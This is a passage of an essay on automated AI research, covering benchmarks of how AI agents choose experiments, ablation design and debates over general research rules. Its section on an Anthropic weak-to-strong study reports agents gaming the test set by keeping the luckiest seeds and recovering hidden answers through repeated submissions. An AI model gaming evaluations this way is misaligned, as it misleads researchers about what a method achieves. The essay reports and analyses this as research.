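*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on newer models. It gave AI agents simulated systems with about 25 controls each, such as a greenhouse whose output had dropped. The agents could run up to 15 experiments to find a fix that recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement. In some systems, two controls worked mainly in combination, like A and B above. GPT-6 Astra fixed 61% of these, GPT-6.1 Sol 50% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 3%. In others, two independent causes each explained part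 of the loss, and no model fixed more than 6% of them.

The figures for Astra and Sol come from just six systems of each kind, which each model attempted three times. The test is harder than real research in one respect, because the designers assigned the controls' effects at random, so background knowledge was unreliable. But the difficulty with combinations is realistic. Twenty-five controls form 300 pairs, so an agent with 15 experiments has to guess which combinations are worth trying. Chen and colleagues found that agents that tried a working fix almost always recommended it, which suggests choosing experiments was harder for them than interpreting the results.

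Some failures are more basic. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models produce machine learning papers with little human help, three of which failed. In one project, the agents ran the experiment with a single seed despite clear instructions. They also went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison with it meaningless. Another plan assumed a fixed dataset for an algorithm that has to collect new data as it learns.

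Four attempts with models from 2025 can't show how often current systems make such mistakes. They do illustrate that a model can fail to apply a rule it could presumably have explained, such as the rule against relying on one seed. People do this too. Trehan and Chopra admit they didn't record the changes to their own system as ablations, so they can't easily tell which changes led to their one success.

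### Ablations for very large models

Thorough ablations use a lot of compute. Engstrom's team had enough to test every combination of only four of the nine extras. That took 16 versions, each with five seeds and its own learning-rate search. Testing all nine would have taken 512 versions. A developer who trains one very large model would double the compute by repeating the run with a single part removed. Lipton and Steinhardt conceded that ablation can be impractical for this reason, and added that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, because researchers can also learn from robustness checks and from studying a model's errors.

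A better design needs fewer runs. Suppose a method has four parts and scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds. Running the full method and four single removals with eight seeds each takes 40 runs. Running all 16 combinations once takes 16 runs, and each part is present in eight of them and absent from the other eight. The average effect of each part then has the same standard error, 0.25, as it would with eight seeds per version. An interaction between two parts has a standard error of 0.5, so one of 3.5 points would be seven standard errors from zero. However, this design measures a part's average effect across all combinations, which may differ from the drop in score when that part is removed from the finished method.

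She can also run the ablations on small models. If training text grows in proportion to model size, training all 16 versions at 130 million parameters would together take less than a fifth of the compute of one run at 1.2 billion.

Small-scale results may not hold at larger scales, though, as the shrinking optimizer speed-ups showed. Most changes probably have little effect on the scaling slope, so a part's contribution at one small size is a reasonable first guess at its contribution at larger sizes, but the guess will sometimes be wrong.

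A researcher can repeat the ablation at two sizes to see whether the contribution changes, but noise means this takes many runs. Suppose a part adds 0.5 points to a small model and 0.25 to a larger one. To put that change two standard errors from zero, she would need 64 seeds for each version at each size, or 256 runs. She could reduce the noise by measuring loss on held-out text, which is often steadier than a score on a short test. Without a less noisy measure, she can only check whether parts with large effects transfer.

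For a very large model, it makes sense to save large ablation runs for components that add a lot of compute. If a component slows training by 10%, removing it in one large run could save as much compute as the test used. A component that adds almost no compute can stay without proof that it helps. However, an automated researcher that adds such components every week would build up many untested pairs, since twenty components already form 190. This would make it harder to work out why a new idea failed.

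## Whether general rules are enough to choose well

The rules about tuning, scale and ablations are mostly still useful, but the argument for relying on them holds only if they also give researchers most of what they need to choose well.

### Weak methods

AI researchers argued about a version of this question decades before language models. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, claimed in *Heuristic Programming* (1969) that methods lose power as they gain generality. A method that assumes very little about its problem works on many problems, but it can use little information about any of them. He called such methods weak. One example is hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help.

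Searching a list for a name shows the trade-off between a method's generality and its speed. Checking the entries one by one works on any list, but with a thousand names it takes about 500 checks on average. Repeatedly halving the range takes at most ten, but it only works if the list is in alphabetical order, because it uses that order to rule out half the remaining names with each check.

Edward Feigenbaum reached a similar conclusion by building DENDRAL, a program he and his colleagues at Stanford began in the 1960s. It worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg argued that general problem solvers were too weak to perform at a high level, and that DENDRAL did well because it contained so much chemistry. They thought people also relied on specialized knowledge,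 and that their expertise transferred very little from one specialty to another.

Sutton's history of AI seems to contradict this, since search and learning are weak methods in Newell's sense and they eventually beat systems full of expert knowledge. The two views are compatible if the need for knowledge depends on how many trials are possible. A chess program can examine millions of positions a second, so it needs to know little about each one, but a researcher with enough compute for three experiments needs more knowledge to choose them well. The same is true of an automated researcher whenever its trials are training runs, even if its thinking between them takes little compute.

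### Shared rules and different choices

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn raised a different difficulty in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). He listed five standards for judging a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These are very general, and he thought scientists had always used them. Yet scientists who accepted all five still chose different theories, and Kuhn didn't think either side had to be irrational.

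One reason is that each standard is vague when applied to a real case. Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy was no simpler than Ptolemy's for calculating a planet's position, but it needed less machinery to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions. The standards also conflict. Copernicus's astronomy did badly on consistency, because a moving earth clashed with the physics of his day. Kuhn concluded that the standards work as values, which influence a choice without determining it.

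The general rules of AI research can conflict in the same way. Suppose idea X has already beaten a well-tuned baseline but seems to scale poorly, while idea Y has weaker evidence but a steeper scaling curve. A researcher gives X 8 points out of 10 for evidence and 3 for scaling, and gives Y 4 and 8. If evidence counts for 60% of the total, X wins by 6.0 to 5.6. If it counts for 40%, Y wins by 6.4 to 5.0. Two researchers could agree on every rule and score but still run different experiments because they chose different weights. The right weights depend on facts about the project, such as how much compute it will have next year.

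Kuhn thought this kind of disagreement was useful because it lets some scientists develop a new theory while others defend the old one until the evidence is clear. Ten thousand copies of one automated researcher might lose that benefit, since they would probably weigh the rules the same way and choose alike.

### Rejecting bad experiments saves compute

General rules could still prevent a lot of waste. Some experiments are set up so that no one can learn much from them. For example, a simple rule would have stopped Trehan and Chopra's agents from testing a hypothesis against a baseline that was far too weak.

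Suppose general rules let the researcher reject ten of her thirty ideas without losing any of the three good ones. Three random picks from the remaining twenty include at least one good idea 40% of the time, about as often as four or five picks from the full list. In general, if a share $w$ of her compute would have gone to worthless experiments and the rules remove all of them, her budget stretches by a factor of

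$$\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

Rejecting a third of the experiments is like having 1.5 times as much compute, and rejecting half is like having twice as much. This benefit would remain after almost any change in technique.

But following rules also uses compute. Running every experiment with two seeds doubles the compute each one needs, so she breaks even only if doing so keeps her from wasting half of her original budget. And once she has thrown out the ten bad plans, she still has twenty sound ones, and rules about what makes an experiment sound can't rank them.

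### TasteVal

*TasteVal*, a benchmark that P-Zero Research introduced in October 2026, offers the most direct evidence so far about how well AI systems choose experiments. It has eight tasks from AI research, including selecting training text, fine-tuning models and modeling human preferences. The developers keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but published one they had decided not to use. In that task, a researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion of raw web text in nine languages, and the score is the loss of a small model trained on the selection.

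Two agents divide the work so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments in words and interprets the results but can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment and reports what happened without drawing conclusions or suggesting what to try next. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed instead of filling the gap. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time, and experiments run one at a time.

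The developers also recruited 24 human experts who had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant literature, then directed the same Coder with the same budgets. They couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

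The main measure is the *compute multiplier*,

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)},$$

where $C(s)$ is the compute needed to reach a score $s$, and $s$ is the final score of whichever run did worse. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare with the experts directly, so the developers compared them with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5 and converted the result.

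| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
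| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

The final score is scaled so that a deliberately naive submission gets 0 and the best human attempt gets 1. Opus 5.5 was much faster than the experts but finished only 14% higher on this scale. Its multiplier of 2.3 corresponds to matching the experts' final result after about 17 of the 40 hours. Of the three leading models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval that excludes 1, so the other two may be no better than the best human attempts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks. When everyone is scored on the other seven, Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.25.

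The intervals are wide mainly because the multipliers vary enormously between tasks, and the developers trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before, but the final score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have therefore become much quicker at getting good results, while the results have improved more slowly. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, so a comparison at equal cost would probably favor the model more.

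The tasks are easier than most research in some ways. Each gives the Researcher a problem to solve, a fast score with little noise, and work that fits on one chip. Because the problem is given, *TasteVal* tests the choice of experiments within a project but not the choice of project.

### Where the lead might come from

The transcripts suggest that the researchers who followed general rules most closely did not do best, which is evidence that such rules do not supply most of the skill. In the strongest human attempts, the experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. The experts also typically changed one thing per experiment. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, bundled several training runs into one experiment, and seldom abandoned an idea partway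 through except because of bugs. *TasteVal* judges models to be worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant.

Fable 5.1 nevertheless did about as well as the experts, and perhaps better. Some of its skill probably came from something other than careful method, such as a wide knowledge of published techniques. Filtering is also unlikely to explain the multiplier of 2.3. By the formula above, filtering alone could have given Opus 5.5 that gain only if the best experts had wasted about 57% of their compute on experiments that it would have skipped.

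The developers' analysis of the submissions supports the same conclusion. They had a language model with web search classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe, *composed* ones combined published components in a new way, *modified* ones changed the structure of a component, and *invented* ones contained a component not found in the literature. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from runs above that were composed. None of the 540 were invented, and the developers also found no inventions in about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best tenth of runs.

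Composing a good submission requires field-specific knowledge of which components exist and which are likely to work together. But better models may compose more often just because they are better at everything. Composition also doesn't explain the models' lead over humans, because 72% of the human submissions were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified.

In a further experiment, the developers hid the scoring method and validation data on four tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, although neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. In almost every run, both models built their own evaluation set, as a general rule would advise. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.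 Opus 5 probably knew better which data to use when applying the rule.

In the other test, Opus 5 couldn't sit idle between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its compute efficiency was an estimated 1.38 times as high with this rule, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18. The model commonly showed two general habits, writing down numerical predictions before seeing results and listing the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It also searched the literature much more widely, which would have added to its specific knowledge. Any gain could have come from the habits, the reading or the extra thought.

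None of this is a causal test, because nobody made some Researchers repeat their runs and stopped others from doing so. Fable 5.1 might have done even better with repeats, and the finding about seeds concerns Fable 5.1 rather than Opus 5.5, which has the clearer lead. The design of the benchmark also matters. Repeating a run is less useful when scores have little noise, and a Researcher that repeats one in four of its experiments has 20% less compute for new ones. On noisier problems, the experts' habits might have worked better.

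### Broad direction and concrete choice

The test in *IdeaTaste* includes the choice of project. Language models receive a research area's literature up to the end of 2025 and write proposals, which the benchmark compares with papers that researchers published in the area in 2026. It covers four areas, including code generation and automated research, and six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in the experiments. The benchmark also compares the 2026 papers with one another to set a human baseline.

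On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the papers that researchers cited, and 18% in matching their ideas. Another language model compared the ideas part by part to see where they diverged. These figures are for automated research, where each model wrote 300 proposals on assigned topics, and give the percentage of 2026 papers for which the judge found a match.

| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
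|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Motivation | 38.3 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| Approach | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Research plan | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both models matched human papers on problems and motivations far more often than on approaches and plans. Much of that decline comes from approaches being more specific, since human papers also seldom share one. Relative to the human level, DeepSeek fell from 18% on problems to 3% on plans, while Llama 4 Scout did slightly better on approaches (35%) than on problems (28%).

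One example concerns mixture-of-experts models that have to fetch some of their parts from slower memory. A 2026 paper trained the component that selects those parts to reuse recent ones. One AI proposal took the same approach. Another left the model unchanged and predicted which parts it would need, so that they could be fetched early. A general rule such as "reduce the slowest step" fits both approaches, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

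The direction can even be right in some detail without leading to the same idea. When DeepSeek agents in automated research had assigned topics and could see one another's work, they covered most of the tasks and most of the methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. They matched hardly any more ideas than agents without that help. A map of the area's common tasks and methods helped least, ranking last for citation matching in 19 of 24 settings. Knowing what is popular is specific knowledge too, but apparently not the kind that leads to a good plan. Larger populations of agents didn't close the gap either, and none had ideas as varied as the human researchers', which makes Kuhn's point about the value of disagreement more pressing.

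A proposal that differs from every human paper might still be good, so eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave the AI proposals 50 for expected success and the human papers 71. For AI proposals that matched no human paper and human papers that matched no AI proposal, the ratings were 47 and 72. Reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated and mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work, so their guesses about authorship may have influenced the ratings. The reviewers were also predicting success, not observing it. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, so matching human ideas is a poor measure of quality.

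*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found what looks like the opposite pattern in political science. For its benchmark, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each saw summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, and then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, judging which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

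GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all leading models released since January 2026 have won more often than they lost. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some outside event separates otherwise similar groups. Their questions were much less successful. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the design comparisons, but no OpenAI model won half of the question comparisons. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly above the human baseline on questions.

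So models seem better at problems than approaches in AI research, and better at designs than questions in political science. The two benchmarks measure different things, which probably explains much of the contrast. In *IdeaTaste*, a proposed problem counts as a match if some researcher worked on it, however unimportant it was, whereas graders in SnyderBench had to judge importance. Also, credible designs for studying cause and effect follow principles that apply to many topics, while an approach in AI research usually names a technique. If this is right, SnyderBench is decent evidence that a model can do very well with general rules where a field has worked them out, though it still needs to know about a suitable event in American politics. The comparison with Snyder's papers may also make the models look better than they are, because many of the papers are decades old and standards for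 such designs may have risen since.

The result about questions is weaker than it looks because Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. They suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in their field, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. If either is true, models can't reliably win such comparisons, and neither general rules nor specific knowledge would help much.

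### Predicting which idea wins

Asking people which idea they prefer avoids having to run it, but it can't show who is right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared optimizers) used published results instead. They collected pairs of methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

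Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that works with human language, tried 45 of the test pairs. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9%). Choosing the best person for each topic after seeing the scores raised this to 27 (60.0%). A system built on GPT-4.1, with fine-tuning and a search of earlier papers, got 29 right (64.4%), which is close to a tie with the best experts.

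The experts presumably knew the general rules of their field but still did no better than chance. Mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled them, and a general rule against being impressed by mathematics might have prevented that. The task also differs somewhat from what researchers do. Each pair came from a paper that had already reported both results, so obviously bad ideas had mostly been filtered out, and nine minutes with a summary is less time than a researcher would spend on a real decision.

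GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before fine-tuning and 77% after it on the full test set. Fine-tuning on its own written reasoning didn't help, leaving it at 48%. In a test on 600 pairs, adding the abstracts of related papers lowered the unmodified model's accuracy from 42.0% to 38.8%, while adding summaries of the full papers raised it to 53.0%. Wen and colleagues note that abstracts often leave out details such as ablations and comparisons with specific baselines. The retrieval test is fairly good evidence that specific knowledge helps, because only the information given to the model changed.

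The gain from fine-tuning is harder to interpret. When Wen's team fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5 on the same data, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 had both better general reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI research, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Fine-tuning could also teach broad patterns, such as a tendency for specialized methods to win. The team tested 289 such patterns. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a pattern favored the winner and 68.5% when it didn't, so it seems to have learned some broad patterns and much that they don't cover.

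The system also correctly predicted the results of 21 of 33 unpublished comparisons (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each comparison was between a new idea and its baseline, so tending to favor one side could also raise the score if that side usually won.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, followed up with much smaller models of about 8 billion parameters. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and fine-tuned the models. Fine-tuning raised the best model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 without fine-tuning scored 61.1%. They then tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

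| Model | Language tasks | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first (best variant) | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The fine-tuned model's 16-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared outside its own field. The pairs from other fields were probably harder, since GPT-5 also did worse on them, but GPT-5 lost only 15 points while the fine-tuned model lost 31. About half of the fine-tuned model's drop may therefore have occurred because some of its knowledge applied only to language tasks.

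Some of the improvement carried over, but it may not reflect better research judgment. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same idea after the order of the pair was swapped. Independent guesses would score 25%, and the unmodified model scored below that because it tended to choose ideas by their position. After training, the models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of the pairs on language tasks. If they were as consistent in other fields, guessing would score about 43%, not far below 49%.

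The explanations from the variant that did best in other fields often shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. "Prefer the newer method" is a general rule, since it names no technique. It probably works quite well on leaderboards, but it doesn't help a researcher choose among thirty new ideas.

The same variant had a stronger result on an independent test set, the pairs that Wen and colleagues had built. It scored 67.5% without further training, well above unmodified GPT-4.1 but below the 77% of Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system. Those pairs cover several fields and include language tasks, so the change of domain may be smaller here. Mule and colleagues haven't yet shown that the predictions improve a working research project. Whether such predictions hold up on later papers is a separate question that matters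 more as research speeds up.

*TasteVal* also tested prediction within a project by having models estimate the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier experiments from the same run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, of which at least 0.21 was unavoidable noise. The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. Even with current results from the project they were predicting, their errors were still roughly twice as large as noise alone would produce, so specific knowledge isn't enough either.

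*TASTE*, another benchmark, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer, using 92 pairs. According to *IdeaTaste*, models still trail experts at this comparison. A model that agrees with experts would be useful for assigning work they would approve of, but the 48.9% in Wen's study is a reason not to treat expert preference as the right answer.

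### The missing experiment

These studies compare researchers who differ in both kinds of knowledge. Measuring how much each kind contributes would require giving one researcher only general rules and another only current specifics, then having both work on the same problems. A full design also needs a researcher with neither and one with both.

Language models make this feasible. The experimenter could take a model whose training data ended a few years ago, block its web search, and set it tasks that depend on later methods. One version would get a checklist of general rules, with a monitor to reject any experiment that broke them. Another would get a file of current techniques, settings and results, without any advice on method. *TasteVal* already has a fixed Coder and a monitor that reviews every experiment description, so it would need only modest changes. The Coder would have to be an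 older model too, or it might supply current knowledge.

Suppose the compute multipliers came out at 0.5 with neither kind of help, 0.7 with the rules, 1.0 with the specifics, and 2.0 with both. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the total gain that the rules achieve alone is

$$\frac{\ln(0.7/0.5)}{\ln(2.0/0.5)} \approx 24\%.$$

The specifics alone would achieve 50%, and the remaining 26% would require both the specifics and the rules. If the second premise is right, the rules' share should be well above half. A large combined effect would count against the premise, because the rules would then lose much of their value as the specifics went out of date.

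Nobody can remove the general rules from a model trained on thousands of papers, so the version given only specifics would still contain them. The experiment would instead measure the effect of enforcing the rules. That may be more useful to know, since models don't always follow rules they can state.

The sample would also have to be larger than current ones. *TasteVal* compared two ways of running Opus 4.8, with 48 runs each, and estimated a ratio of 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. With that much uncertainty, two versions would have to differ by a factor of about 1.6 before the difference was clear, so the rules' 1.4-fold effect in the invented example could easily go undetected. Four versions with 48 runs each would cost about $56,000 at *TasteVal*'s prices for Opus 4.8. Adding tasks would probably help more than adding runs on the same eight.

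An easier first step would be to test a checklist of general rules on pairs of ideas with known results. Wen's team has tested a model with and without detailed papers, but not with such a checklist. Neither version of the test covers the choice that began this discussion, in which a researcher picks three ideas from thirty. To test that, someone would have to run all thirty.

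## What faster research does to each kind of rule

Nobody has measured how much of a researcher's skill comes from general rules and how much from specific bets. A simple model shows that the split matters a great deal once research speeds up.

### A two-part model

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the chance of an experiment succeeding is

$$p = G + S \cdot 2^{-a/h}.$$

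Here $G$ is what general rules contribute, $S$ is what specific bets contribute when they are fresh, $a$ is the age of the researcher's specific knowledge in months, and $h$ is the half-life of that knowledge. She updates it every $\tau$ months, so its age climbs from zero to $\tau$ and then starts again. Her average success rate over a cycle is

$$\bar{p} = G + S\,\frac{h}{\tau \ln 2}\left(1 - 2^{-\tau/h}\right).$$

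Suppose a researcher updates her heuristics every six months. If specific bets lapse after a fixed amount of research, their half-life falls from 24 months to 2.4 when the field does ten times as much research each month, which is shorter than the time between her updates.

| General part | Specific part | Average success, half-life 24 months | Average success, half-life 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
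| 25 points | 5 points | 29.6% | 27.4% |
| 15 points | 15 points | 28.8% | 22.1% |
| 5 points | 25 points | 28.0% | 16.9% |

The three researchers perform about equally well at the old pace. At the new pace, the one who relies mostly on general rules loses about two points, and the one who relies mostly on specific bets loses eleven.

Progress can speed up even when the success rate falls. If the researcher with the even split also runs ten times as many experiments, she gets about 7.7 times as many successes as before. She is worse off only if other people's research makes her knowledge obsolete while her own compute stays the same.

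The model holds $G$ constant, which assumes that general rules last. The historical evidence for this assumption comes from periods when experiments were slow and expensive, and an automated researcher could change both their speed and their cost.

### When trials become cheap

Researchers usually compare versions of a method on a validation set and keep a separate test set for the final check. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 questions, and every version would answer 70% correctly in the long run. Luck alone then gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The best of ten versions will score about 72.2% on average, the best of 100 about 73.6%, and the best of 10,000 about 75.6%. Real versions get many of the same questions wrong, which would shrink the effect. Some are also better than others, so trying more versions still helps, but the more researchers try, the more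 the winner's score overstates its quality.

Faster research also changes rules of thumb about noise. If a researcher accepts any gain above two standard errors and tests three useless ideas, she has about a 7% chance of accepting at least one. If an automated researcher tests 10,000 useless ideas the same way, it will accept about 230. To bring the chance of any mistake back to 7%, it would have to require about 4.35 standard errors, which takes nearly five times as many runs per comparison. Researchers still need to rule out luck, but a threshold of two standard errors is too low for that many tests.

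*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more troublesome form of this problem. The researchers gave teams of nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, the open research question of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This mimics a future in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap a method recovered, where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents couldn't see the correct test answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

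Because agents could score as many submissions as they liked, the test set in effect became another validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many different seeds, kept the luckiest, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Agents also worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Capping submissions suppressed them only when the cap was as strict as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

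"Keep a held-out test set" is a very general rule, and it worked in the past partly because people were rarely able or willing to check their test scores thousands of times. The contents of the test set also matter. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data did well even on test questions chosen to be harder than the training questions. The team therefore recommends testing the agents' discoveries on new datasets.

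When trials take little compute, researchers can also replace a rule with a better one. An automated researcher working with small models might be able to test all 1,024 combinations of ten parts and measure their interactions directly, instead of removing one part at a time.

A shared rule gives no copy of a system an edge over the others, and it may also make them redundant. When the nine agents chose their own directions, they soon crowded into a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Another nine, each assigned a different, loosely worded direction, improved faster and finished with a higher score. If a direction either works or fails for everyone who tries it, and each has a 20% chance of working, nine agents on nine directions have an 87% chance of at least one success, while nine agents on three directions have a 49% chance.

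Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity, but they supplied the list of directions. If each direction had a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of nine works would be only 17%, so someone still has to choose directions worth trying.

### Is there a fixed core of method?

Philosophers of science have argued over whether any rule of method survives every change in circumstances. The clearest version of this dispute was between Larry Laudan and John Worrall in 1988 and 1989, and Sankey (1996) reconstructs it in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*. Laudan had proposed that a science can rationally change its methods and aims as well as its theories, because each can be grounds for revising the others. For instance, a factual discovery may show that a method doesn't work or that an aim can't be achieved.

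Worrall objected that this leads to relativism. If no standard stays fixed, scientists can judge a field's progress only by their current standards, and people with other standards could disagree without either side being wrong. He concluded that science needs an unchanging core of principles for judging theories.

Laudan replied that constancy does not justify a method, since people could follow a bad one for a thousand years. He argued that a method needs evidence that it serves its purpose better than its rivals do. In a separate series of papers beginning in 1987, he treated every rule of method as a claim about means and ends that can be tested against experience. On this reading, Karl Popper's rule against ad hoc hypotheses, which scientists add merely to rescue a theory, becomes "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses".

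Worrall answered that evidence for one rule always relies on another rule for weighing evidence. To end this regress, scientists eventually have to stop arguing and simply assert a few basic principles. Laudan had already proposed stopping at the principle that if one kind of action has consistently promoted an aim and its rivals have not, we should expect the same in future. He thought that if this principle was unsound, no general rule was sound.

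So Laudan ended up with something close to a fixed core himself. Sankey defends him by pointing out that even this principle depends on induction continuing to work, so it is revisable in theory. In practice, a researcher who gave it up couldn't learn from experience. The disagreement that matters for AI research is over how much belongs in the core.

Fair tuning is a strong candidate for a durable rule, because unequal tuning biases a comparison between any methods. Laudan's approach would still require the rule to state an aim, since the method that performs best after thorough tuning may not be the one that performs best with almost none.

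The preference for methods that improve with scale fits Laudan's account much better than Worrall's. Sutton argues from the history of chess, Go, speech and vision that general methods kept winning as compute grew, so we should expect them to win again. Laudan's principle allows exactly this kind of argument. The preference is therefore reliable only to the extent that the future resembles the past, including in the continued growth of compute budgets.

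Part of ablation fits each of the two views. The need to tell a real effect from luck probably belongs in the core. Removing parts one at a time is one way to do this, and it suits a period when runs are expensive and parts mostly act separately.

The scaling laws are a good test of Worrall's worry about judging progress. The 2022 advice improved on the 2020 advice for anyone who wanted the lowest loss from a training budget, but it is no longer the best for developers who also want to keep running costs low. These judgments are still objective, because each piece of advice can be right or wrong about the aim it was meant to serve. Laudan therefore seems to be right about the working rules of AI research. Worrall's core is probably real, but it has too little content to help anyone choose among thirty ideas.

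An automated researcher could apply this by storing each rule with its purpose and the conditions it depends on. For example, if it stored "Remove one part at a time, because runs are expensive" instead of only the instruction, it would know to reconsider the rule if runs became cheaper.

### Relearning the specifics

A stronger version of the argument for general rules is that they can be useful without predicting which approaches will succeed, if they help a researcher find out quickly what currently works. A researcher who knows how to run a fair comparison, notice a dead end and decide what to check next could replace her specific bets as fast as they expired.

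In the two-part model, this means updating more often. With an even split and a half-life of 2.4 months, updating once a month raises average success from 22.1% to 28.0%. Updating every 18 days restores the original 28.8%, because only the ratio of the update interval to the half-life matters.

But updating uses compute that could go to experiments. If each update takes a tenth of a month's compute, she does best by updating about every six weeks, and achieves about 25.4 successes per hundred experiments' worth of compute. If updates also needed only a tenth as much compute, she would lose nothing. The stronger version therefore depends on whether relearning speeds up along with the rest of research.

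In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested which general strategies help a system learn about a new problem. They gave six AI research agents 18 machine learning tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones). Each agent started from an established method and had 100 attempts to improve it, with three separate runs per task. All six used the language model GPT-5.4 and the same software for editing code and running experiments, so they differed mainly in how they decided what to try next.

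The simplest agent, Autoresearch, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score rises. One of the most elaborate, The AI Scientist v2, maintains a branching tree of versions and a journal of what it has learned. Their average improvements on test data were almost equal, at 0.192 and 0.193, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible scores. The other four agents' averages ranged from 0.132 to 0.178.

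Zou and colleagues suspected that the best strategy depends on how common improvements are. Taking each improvement as it comes is efficient when many small changes help, but an agent that accepts only immediate gains gets stuck when most changes fail. They built a seventh agent that starts like Autoresearch, then branches out from its best earlier versions after a set number of steps without progress. It averaged 0.208.

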